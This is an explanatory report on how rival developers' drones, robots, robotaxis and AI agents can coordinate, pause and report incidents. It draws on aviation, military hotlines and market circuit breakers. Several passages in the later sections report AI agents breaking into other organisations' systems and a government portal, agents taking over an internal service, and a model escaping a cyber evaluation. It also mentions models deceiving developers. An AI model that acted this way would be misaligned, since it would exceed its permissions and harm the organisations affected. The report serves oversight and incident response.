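During a flight, the supplier compares the drone's position with its blocks. If the drone leaves them, or if position reports stop for too long, the supplier files new blocks showing where the drone might go and warns suppliers with flights nearby. Those suppliers may then ask for the drone's live position, which they cannot do while it is on plan. A drone that stays off plan past a time limit cannot return to normal status on that flight. Rivals therefore see each other's data only where their flights might meet,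 and see more when something goes wrong.

ASTM estimates that this kind of planning makes mid-air collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how often drones leave their plans and how many operators take part. If participating operators fly 90% of the drones, 19% of encounters still involve at least one non-participant's drone, so even perfect planning among participants would cut collisions only about fivefold. For a hundredfold cut, participants would have to fly about 99.5% of the drones.

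### Who has to yield

Suppose two firms plan deliveries that cross the same school.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Filed at | 9:50 | 9:56 |
| Altitude over the school | 60–80 m | 70–90 m |
| Time over the school | 10:02:00–10:03:30 | 10:03:00–10:04:00 |

The blocks overlap by ten metres of altitude and thirty seconds, so the plans conflict. F3548 lets the regulator decide whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If they may not, Firm A's flight keeps its place because it was planned first, and B has to change. B could cross 31 seconds later, fly at 81 to 101 metres or go around the school. ASTM deliberately leaves that choice to each firm's software.

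Now suppose B is carrying blood to a hospital. According to Lamprecht, in *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document from the drone company DroneUp, the US programme added two priority levels in 2026 and required participants to pass a test of the new version by 6 March. An operator must justify high priority to a committee, and a high-priority flight may then overlap planned or active low-priority ones. If A's drone is still on the ground when B files its plan, A must remove the conflict before take-off. If A's drone is already flying, A's operator gets a warning, but both plans remain valid. The two drones then depend on their pilots or on tactical avoidance to stay apart, and F3548 does not cover tactical avoidance.

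Firms benefit from high priority, so they will be tempted to overstate how urgent their flights are. Lamprecht noted that partners had asked to track the effects of high-priority flights but that the monthly report template did not yet cover them. Without those figures, the committee would struggle to tell which firm was overusing high priority.

The first-planned rule also favours some businesses over others. A pharmacy that schedules deliveries a day ahead will nearly always get priority over a café that launches three minutes after an order. Evans, Egorov and Munn observe in the Airbus paper *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM* that aviation has long accepted first come, first served, but that its fairness is unclear when firms plan separately. CNA (2023), a US research organisation, describes a 2020 simulation of two operators with overlapping territories, in which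 delays became significantly unequal when operators filed later and traffic grew heavier.

F3548 has no fairness requirement, but it requires logging data that could support one later. ASTM has since opened a revision that covers priority, negotiation and fairness. Postponing the argument over fairness was probably sensible, since the firms could agree on a yielding rule while traffic was light and the rule burdened them little. The rule will be harder to revise once some of them depend on it.

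### Rival firms over Dallas

The FAA's *UFT Final Report* describes trials from July 2022 to April 2023 in which six suppliers, including Wing, Collins and OneSky, tested parts of the standard. In July 2024 the FAA authorised Wing and Zipline to deliver packages in the same airspace near Dallas. Wing and another delivery firm, Manna, also used the standard to keep live flights apart there. Participants signed letters of intent to share data, and the FAA limited them to uncontrolled airspace below 400 feet (about 120 metres).

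In May 2025, Flytrex and Wing announced that they were using the standard in daily commercial deliveries (*Flytrex, Wing Implement Commercial Strategic Flight Coordination in Overlapping Airspace*). *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) gives the companies' results for January and February 2026, when they made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace over the Texas towns of Little Elm and Wylie. Both firms flew on 30 of 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlap a day. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The wider US programme had 17 suppliers and operators in January.

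The companies reported no conflicts in 8,000 flights. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a conflict here means two overlapping flight plans, which the software is designed to reject. It would be more useful to know how often a drone left its blocks while a rival's drone was nearby, but McNabb's article does not give that figure. Even if "conflict" meant a near miss, zero in that many flights would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

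The drones in the scheme can also hit objects with no filed flight plan, such as cranes. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones struck the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. F3548 lets authorised bodies mark areas to avoid, but this helps only if one of them has marked the area around the crane.

Rules for the whole country were still pending in early December 2026. The FAA proposed its Part 108 rule in August 2025 to allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, and the proposal also covers traffic-management services. Its most disputed part concerns encounters with crewed aircraft. According to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), drones would normally have the right of way, except:

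- when the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position
- in the controlled airspace around busier airports
- when the aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over the most densely populated areas

AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the original comments dealt with right of way. The FAA took further comments on the subject until 11 February. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. On 3 December, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July. It also mentioned a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that found gaps in the FAA's planning to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

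The proposal gives pilots a strong reason to broadcast their position. But it requires the pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter to give way to a small drone they may not be able to see. A right-of-way rule works better when it requires whoever can detect the other craft to yield.

### How airliners choose opposite manoeuvres

Airliners carry a tactical layer that works across manufacturers. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a unit in each aircraft that operates independently of air traffic control. International rules require such a unit on aircraft that weigh more than 5,700 kg or can carry more than 19 passengers. Several companies make the units, and all of them implement the same published logic:

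1. Each unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. From the distance and closing speed, it estimates how long remains until the two aircraft are closest.
2. At somewhere between 20 and 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the crew gets a warning to look for traffic.
3. At between 15 and 35 seconds, the unit compares a climb with a descent and picks the one that leaves more vertical distance, with a preference for not crossing the other aircraft's altitude.
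4. The unit sends its choice to the other aircraft by radio as a restriction. If it has chosen to descend, the message rules out passing below. A unit that receives this message before choosing has to pick a climb.
5. If both units choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, they compare addresses. Every aircraft has a unique 24-bit address, and the unit with the higher one reverses its choice.

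The tie-break, which gives the climb to the aircraft with the lower address, works because it is arbitrary and both makers built it in beforehand. Neither maker needs to see the other's code or trust its intentions, and neither could gain by breaking the rule, since its own customers would be on one of the two aircraft.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL cargo Boeing with a crew of two were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them was covering two workstations alone. Maintenance had disabled part of the radar software that warned of conflicts, and the main phone lines were down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call but could not get through.

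The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's unit instructed its crew to climb, and the Boeing's unit instructed its crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their unit. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, and the controller, who did not know about the units' instructions, repeated the order. The two aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

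Both units had worked. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed its unit and the other obeyed the controller.

| | Boeing follows its unit and descends | Boeing ignores its unit and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows its unit and climbs** | They miss | They miss |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | They collide | They miss |

Given the altitudes they flew, any of the other three combinations would probably have kept the aircraft apart. The crews could have survived if both had given priority to the same source of instructions, whichever one it was.

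Besides criticising the people involved, the German investigators found that international regulations, national regulations and crew manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described following the controller's instructions correctly as the most important way to avoid a collision, and the unit as an additional aid. Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets had come within about 100 metres of each other when one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with its unit's. The International Civil Aviation Organization clarified the rule only after Überlingen. Pilots must now follow the unit even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports that the unit has given an instruction, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

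Rival developers should therefore agree in advance on one ranking of instructions, which each of them builds into its software and teaches its staff. The ranking airlines use is longer than the Überlingen case suggests, since warnings of an imminent stall or ground collision outrank the collision-avoidance unit. For drones, DroneUp's planning document states that flight priority must never affect the pilot's operational control, which puts the pilot above the traffic plan. The document does not specify what happens if one firm's pilot overrides an automatic manoeuvre that a rival's drone is relying on.

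In the last seconds before a possible collision, the collision unit's instruction should normally override the controller's, because it is based on information only seconds old and matches the instruction in the other cockpit. A controller who speaks to one crew cannot guarantee that match. The same ranking would be wrong for an infusion pump. A nurse beside the patient has information that neither firm's software has, so the nurse's order to stop should win.

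### Robots from several makers in one building

Warehouses and hospitals can often avoid negotiation between rivals because the building has an owner. Many factories use VDA 5050, an interface that the German car industry's association developed with the country's machinery makers. A central controller sends each vehicle a route made of points and the segments between them, but releases only the first part. The vehicle drives to the last released point and waits there until the controller releases more. This lets robots from different makers share a corridor without the makers needing to know anything about each other. VDA 5050 covers the messages but leaves the traffic logic to the controller's supplier, so the building's safety depends heavily on the choice of supplier.

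Open-RMF, an open-source system that grew out of work at a Singapore hospital, lets each robot maker keep its own fleet software. Each fleet has an adapter that posts its robots' expected paths to a shared schedule. When two paths clash, the adapters propose alternatives, including paths that accommodate the other fleet, and a judging program picks the combination with the best score. The building's owner or its contractor decides how the program scores them. Open-RMF also manages lifts and doors, where robots tend to get stuck.

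Some fleets report where their robots are but accept no instructions. Open-RMF can work around one such fleet by having all the others give way to it. Public streets have several such fleets, but Open-RMF's documentation advises against having two in the same space, because nothing could make either yield when they met.

### Rival cars on the same street

The three-way standoff in Austin happened on 25 October 2026, a Formula 1 weekend that brought extra taxis onto the streets, according to 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street*. The World Journal reports that some commenters on the video guessed the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its rear and was following it as if in a queue. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is plausible, since a Zoox looks much the same from both ends. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos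 in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes another incident days later, in which a different Waymo turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos.

Cars from the same company also block each other. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes two Waymos that faced each other at a junction while traffic built up behind them, until one turned right. Identical software can make such standoffs worse, because two cars in the same position tend to hesitate or advance at the same time.

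Traffic law settles a few standoffs between vehicles. In California, when two vehicles meet on a slope too narrow for both, the one going downhill has to yield and back up if necessary. On a narrow flat street, robotaxi firms could use chance instead. Every few seconds, each stuck car would back up with probability *p* and otherwise hold still. The standoff ends when exactly one of them backs up, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) in each round. This probability is highest, at 1/2, when *p* = 1/2. A standoff would then last two rounds on average, and one in 32 would last more than five. The cars would need no radio link and no information about each other's maker.

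Unlike aircraft addresses, the rule gives firms a reason to cheat. A firm could program its cars never to back up. Standoffs would still end within two rounds on average, but the rival's car would always be the one to yield. The cheating would show up quickly in logs, because a car that follows the rule should win about half of its standoffs, and a fleet that follows it has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning 20 in a row.

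Neither a slope rule nor a random one would have cleared the October jam, because the Waymo's software apparently did not register that the Zoox had yielded. A street agreement therefore needs a signal for "I have yielded, go past". This could be as simple as an agreed pattern of lights that rivals' cameras can recognise.

### Do agents from different developers clash more?

Researchers have started to test whether AI agents from different developers coordinate worse than copies of one model. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play small games in which two players share a score and cannot talk beforehand. In one game, the first player sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog. That player can signal by switching a light on or leaving it off, which loses no points; remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal, which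 loses 5 points; or quit, which earns 1 point. The second player can guess the animal, which earns the pair 10 points if correct and loses them 10 if wrong, or quit, which earns half a point.

Players who have agreed that a lit lamp means "cat" score 10 every time. Without an agreement, the second player is as likely to misread the lamp as to read it correctly, so guessing scores 0 on average. Strangers do best by removing the wall, which guarantees 5.

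Most of the models used the lamp anyway. Gemini 3 Pro always lit it for a cat and so did well with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 took the light to mean "dog" when the two models played together, and their reasoning showed that each had treated its own interpretation as natural. Mixed pairs scored well below the guaranteed 5.

Hayler and colleagues had models write programs that could play either role. Programs from two separate runs of the same model clashed, much as programs from different models did. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials without this information but in only about 5% with it, although it had no consistent convention to use instead.

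Copies of one model coordinate better when they have to make the same choice than when they have to make different ones. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) compared such copies with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The copies beat that baseline in most two-player games without communicating. Open-weight models fell below it in games where the players had to choose differently, and most models fell below it in the larger team games. Two robotaxis that meet on a narrow street have to choose differently, because exactly one must back up. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), the best same-model team reached a coordination score of only 17.5% on the hard setting.

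Teams that mix different AI models sometimes perform well. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested models on Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other limited hints. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. This evidence is preliminary and comes from one pairing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that agents trained by trial and error on the cooking game Overcooked performed much worse with unfamiliar partners, while language-model agents did not.

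On this evidence, mixing developers hurts mainly when success depends on an arbitrary convention, and much less when both partners can work out the answer from the situation. All of these experiments used games, not vehicles or medical devices, and most of the models were older than the best ones on sale in December 2026. But better models may not solve the problem. Hayler and colleagues found that extra reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

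Hayler and colleagues also added a short text to the models' instructions, telling agents to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace. Rivals could share this text without revealing anything about their systems. In the lamp game, the agents then consistently removed the wall. Failure rates fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. The text helped much less when models wrote programs, and in some games it made agents so cautious that they never built a convention they could have learned during play.

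General principles like these suit encounters that nobody foresaw. When firms can foresee an encounter, they should agree on a specific convention, because players in the lamp game earn 10 points with an agreed signal and 5 by being cautious.

### A shared pause

When systems interact badly and nobody yet knows why, the operators can stop all of them at once. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The exchanges measure the fall from public prices and stop every trader together, so no firm has to trust its rivals to stop or loses business by stopping alone.

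Even a very short pause in trading can help. During the flash crash of 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Regulators later added five-minute pauses for individual stocks.

A badly set trigger can make things worse. On 4 January 2016, China introduced automatic market-wide trading halts, with a 15-minute stop after a 5% fall and closure for the day at 7%. The market hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the scheme the next day. Many analysts thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, and AI agents that learned where a trigger was set might also rush to act before it took effect.

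Unlike halting a market, pausing a physical system can injure people. A drone has to land somewhere, a patient may need the drug in a pump, and stopped cars can block ambulances. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed and added to the jams. An agreement on pauses therefore has to define a safe state for each kind of system, such as landing at a listed site for a drone or continuing the last doctor-approved dose for a pump. It also has to let a party that isn't competing, such as the city or the hospital, trigger the pause.

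Systems that have stopped also need a rule for restarting. Exchanges reopen after a halt with an auction that gathers orders and sets a single price. Robotaxis on a blocked street would need a set sequence for moving off, or they could block each other again.

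## Contact lines during an incident and reports after it

A shared pause stops every system in a setting, but most incidents start with one firm's system, and often only that firm can shut it down. Anyone being harmed needs a contact line to find the operator and get an answer in time to limit the damage. Reports come days or weeks later and mainly help firms that had no part in the incident, because those firms can check their own systems for the same fault.

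### The duty desk

Suppose a hospital's network staff notice at 2 a.m. that an unfamiliar agent with no signature is copying files from the server that stores infusion-pump settings. The staff write to every operator in the agreement to ask whether the agent is theirs. Each message goes to the operator's *duty desk*, the staffed end of its contact line, and needs only a few fields.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
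|---|---|---|
| Incident number and time | H-0412, 02:07 UTC | Both sides can refer to the same event |
| What the staff saw | Network addresses, exact times, any identifier | Operators can search their own records for a match |
| Likely harm | Wrong pump settings within the hour | The desk can judge urgency |
| Request | Pause, or information only | The desk knows what decision it faces |
| Call-back details | The hospital's entry in the members' directory | The desk can check who is asking |

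The staff should leave out patients' names and commercial data, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may share.

If the hospital sends the question to everyone, every member learns that it is under attack. Hashing the addresses would hide little, because IPv4, which much of the internet still uses, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a computer can hash them all quickly. *Private set intersection*, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists share without revealing the rest, would hide more but needs extra software at both ends. A hospital in a hurry will probably accept the exposure.

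Anyone can phone a drone firm, claim to be a hospital and ask it to ground its fleet. Each desk should therefore sign its messages, as operators sign web requests, and list its public key in the members' directory. An engineer who gets a phone call should hang up and ring the number in the directory. The line should also run on equipment separate from the hospital's network, since an intruder there may be reading its e-mail.

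The person who replies should be an engineer on shift who can search the operator's records and is allowed to answer without waiting for a lawyer. The engineer can answer "yes", "yes, and this customer authorised it", "no match in our records" or "we don't know yet". Members can agree that a "yes" is not an admission of fault, although this binds only the members and not an injured patient. Reasonable deadlines might be one minute for an automatic receipt and 15 minutes for a human answer.

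An agent may belong to a member even if every desk replies "no match". Suppose there is an 80% chance that a member owns the agent, and that a member's search finds its own agent 90% of the time. If every desk replies "no match", there is still a 29% chance that a member owns it (0.08/(0.08 + 0.2)). The hospital can block the agent at once, but it has no grounds for treating the agent's owner as a criminal.

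The operator normally decides whether to pause its own system. The agreement can also require an automatic pause when a signed request matches the operator's records. This pause would apply only to the agent concerned and end after, say, 15 minutes unless an engineer extends it. If a pause causes a loss *C* whether or not the suspicion is correct, and prevents harm *H* when it is, the pause is worth ordering when the probability that the suspicion is correct exceeds *C*/*H*. If *C* is a twentieth of *H*, a pause is justified at any probability above 5%. A rival could abuse such pauses to disrupt a competitor, so members need to record every request and charge for groundless ones.

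### Two navies and a telephone

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships routinely harassed each other. In May 1967, the US destroyer *Walker* scraped against two Soviet destroyers in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It bans simulating attacks on the other side's ships and shining searchlights on their bridges, and it requires ships shadowing the other side's to keep a safe distance. The Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused, so the text leaves the distance to captains' judgment.

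Under the agreement, captains signal their intentions to each other on the spot using agreed codes, naval attachés exchange information about collisions and other incidents, and delegations of naval officers meet every year to review complaints. According to US officials, dangerous incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s, though better political relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall. The agreement did not settle legal disputes. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two US warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the governments disagreed about the right of passage.

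The American and Russian air forces needed a faster channel over Syria, where both were bombing from late 2015. Their October 2015 memorandum set rules of professional conduct in the air, specified radio frequencies for crews, and established a phone line between the US-led air operations centre in Qatar and Russian officers at Hmeimim air base in Syria. The Pentagon described these terms but withheld the text at Russia's request. The two sides did not share intelligence or targets. At busy times in 2017, officers used the phone line about a dozen times a day.

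On 17 September 2016, the coalition bombed Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor after mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. Russia said that more than 60 soldiers died. According to the American investigation, a Russian officer called during the attack but waited 27 minutes for the usual contact, who was away from the desk, instead of giving the message to the officer who answered. The coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes during the wait, and stopped within about five minutes of getting the message. The Americans had also given the Russians the wrong location before the strike, which may have kept the Russians from objecting in time.

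Commercial operators could prevent the 27-minute wait by requiring that anyone on shift be able to receive a message in a standard format and act on it.

In February 2018, a force allied with the Syrian government advanced on a position near Khasham where US troops were stationed. American officers called the line to ask whose force it was, and the Russian officers replied that it was not theirs. US aircraft and artillery then killed about 100 fighters by the first American estimate, and Russian mercenaries were among the dead. The Russian officers may have lied, or they may not have controlled the mercenaries or had full information about them. A duty desk could also wrongly deny that an agent is its firm's when a contractor or customer runs it on the firm's model, so the desk's search should cover those agents too.

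In 2017 Russia twice announced that it was suspending its military contact line with the United States over Syria, first after an American missile strike on a Syrian air base and then after an American jet shot down a Syrian one. US officers indicated that contacts continued. Rival AI developers will also have lawsuits and public quarrels, and their agreement should keep contact lines open during them.

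### The US–China channel

In September 2026, the White House and China's State Council announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's term "SI", for super intelligence.

Little is known about how the U.S.-China channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public materials did not identify who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Trump told reporters that they favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se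 svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* ("US President Donald Trump spoke with his Chinese counterpart Xi Jinping"). By early December, there was no public sign that anyone had used the channel.

Earlier lines between the United States and China have often failed when they were needed. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 mid-air collision near Hainan. The two defence ministries have their own line, but calls require 48 hours' notice. Before the September agreement, Karson and Koh proposed a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, with technical experts at both ends and regular non-emergency exchanges to keep it working.

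Excluding attribution from the channel, meaning the question of who was behind an incident, may make it easier for governments to agree, since neither has to accuse the other or confess. But it would also rule out asking "is this system yours?" In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. If asked, a government could at least confirm that an agent belonged to a company under its jurisdiction and that it had not ordered the intrusion. The other side might not believe this, but it would have a specific claim to check.

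### The time budget

Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 agent actions over about four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. The break-in itself took up part of that time. At that average rate, about 40 actions would occur during a 15-minute wait for a reply, about 1,300 during an eight-hour night, and about 3,800 during a full day.

The number of actions between the first sign of trouble and the stop is the average rate of actions multiplied by the total delay, and each step in the chain adds to that delay. The times below are guesses for a hypothetical incident at the same rate.

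| Step | People only | Mostly automatic |
|---|---|---|
| The victim notices | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| The victim finds whom to ask | 1 hour | Seconds |
| The operator searches its records | 4 hours | 1 minute |
| Someone approves a pause | 30 minutes | None, if a match triggers it |
| The pause takes effect | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total delay | 6 hours 10 minutes | About 4 minutes |
| Actions in that time | About 970 | About 10 |

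In the left-hand column, a faster approval saves little time because the search takes most of it. In the right-hand column, waiting 15 minutes for a person to approve the pause would make the delay almost five times as long. So message routing, the signature check, the search and the first short pause all have to be automatic, and the pause has to put the system into its agreed safe state. The victim should also block the agent on its own side without waiting for anyone. People can decide whether to extend the pause, when to restart, and what to tell the public.

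A desk can search faster if it has a list of outgoing connections rather than full records of agent activity. When OpenAI reviewed its past agent activity after the July break-in, it had to sift through 50 petabytes of data, using AI to flag material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. At 100 bytes per connection, a list of a billion connections a day would fill only 100 gigabytes, which a desk can index and search in seconds.

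The average rate is a crude guide because agents may act in bursts, and most of the 17,000 actions were probably harmless by themselves. On a pump, a single action can release a fatal dose, so the rule has to block the first wrong action. A contact line only limits what follows.

### Notice that came in September

The same OpenAI review found an older breach. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, by e-mail to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the method. OpenAI's Chris Lehane accepted that the company should have been much faster.

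Under OpenAI's *outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws in other organizations' software, a second engineer reviews a flaw that an OpenAI security engineer has found, and OpenAI reports it through the vendor's security e-mail or a private report on GitHub. Those channels suit a bug that has gone unnoticed for years, but during an intrusion a developer needs to reach someone by phone.

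Lehane said that OpenAI contacts the affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. This lets the firm decide how much investigation it needs to be confident, and that investigation could take weeks. He also said that some governments want a deep analysis first and others want to know at once. A two-stage notice would serve both. The operator would send a warning of a possible match on the day it first suspects one and the analysis later, though this would cause some false alarms.

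### The SAFE draft

The most detailed proposal for reports between companies is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is separate from SAFA and the SAFE AI Act. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026, published it as a draft for comment on 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The draft followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and a similar disclosure by Anthropic.

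Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out what members would have to report:

- an AI system gets into or exploits another organisation's system without permission
- an AI system breaches confidential information
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission
- certain near misses

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so an operator whose agent mistook a real network for a simulation would still have to report the event. Members would also preserve the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's steps, its calls to other software, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used.

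The table applies the deadlines to the Hugging Face case, assuming they run from 20 July, when the two firms found the link. The deadline for telling customers comes from Cybersecurity Dive and the others from Axios.

| Duty | Deadline | Date in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | As soon as possible | 20 July |
| Tell customers whose data was credibly exposed | 72 hours | 23 July |
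| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 24 July |
| Publish preliminary facts, when appropriate | 30 days | 19 August |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 18 October |

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, a week after the 30-day mark, although its short statement of 21 July might have counted as preliminary facts. In the Australian case, four business days would have ended on 4 September even if counted from the last day of August. OpenAI sent its e-mail six days after that.

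These deadlines would not have prevented the break-in. Between 5 and 7 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its internal services. If the takeover counted as a reportable near miss, the confidential report would have been due between 9 and 13 July, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. SAFE's analysts would also have needed time to read the report before they could warn anyone.

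SAFE has not been visibly adopted. The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, on 2 September (THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026)). Its website still listed SAFE as an open request for comments at about that time, and there was no public sign of a final version by early December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Systems from all four have broken into other organisations, so the scheme would currently miss the reports it most needs.

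### What NASA's system does differently

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent. That system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached those at its competitor TWA.

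The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of an unsafe event, with a strip at the top for name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions.
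3. NASA removes the identifying details, then stamps the strip and returns it as proof that the person reported.
4. NASA publishes the anonymous accounts and alerts the FAA and airlines to hazards.
5. If the FAA later pursues the reporter for a violation, it waives the penalty as long as the person reported within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years. It can still record the violation.

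SAFE lacks most of this. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a critique from a web-agent company, says SAFE has no independent holder of the data, no immunity from enforcement and no legal safe harbour. The alliance's move to the Linux Foundation partly addresses the first point, since no single vendor now runs it, but the foundation cannot grant immunity.

The comparison with aviation is also limited because NASA hears from individuals, who mostly fear for their licences, while SAFE would hear from companies, which fear lawsuits and lost sales. Hundreds of thousands of pilots could have written an anonymous NASA report, but if SAFE published an account of a frontier model escaping a cyber evaluation, with the month and the type of target, readers could guess which of half a dozen labs it came from. To prevent this, SAFE would have to publish its findings late and combine several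 incidents, or describe only the control that failed.

The FAA's programme for pooling airlines' flight data, which began in 2007, may be a closer model for companies. Airlines send the data to MITRE, a non-profit, which studies them for shared hazards and gives the airlines the results without showing them each other's records.

### Flaw reports and legal duties

Researchers sometimes find that a model can be made to misbehave before any incident occurs. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* introduces FLARE-AI, a way to report such flaws. According to the announcement, even experienced researchers often do not know where to send a flaw, and reporting it to one developer does not speed up reporting it to another. The person who found the flaw has to send it to each developer. A duty desk would fill the same gaps for incidents, and the directory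 of desks could also list where to send flaws.

A flaw report cannot replace an incident report, however. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that there is no patch to issue when a model finds and uses access it should not have reached. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news.

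Governments already require some reports, but most go to a regulator.

| Rule | Who gets the report | Deadline | Who else finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The public, through anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death | Nobody automatically |
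| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | The federal road-safety regulator | 5 days for serious crashes | The public, with some details removed |
| US medical-device rules, for deaths in hospitals | The Food and Drug Administration and the device's maker | 10 working days | The public, through a database |

SB 53 covers a narrow set of events, including loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have qualified only on a generous reading of the law. Any SB 53 report would have gone to an office in California, not to Hugging Face.

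Only the device rule sends the report to the firm that can fix the fault, and even that rule does not fully cover the infusion-pump case. The hospital would notify the pump's maker, but the maker of the prescribing agent might not be told, although the death happened because the two firms meant different things by "authorised". An agreement between rivals should require each firm to forward a report to the other when both firms' systems were involved.

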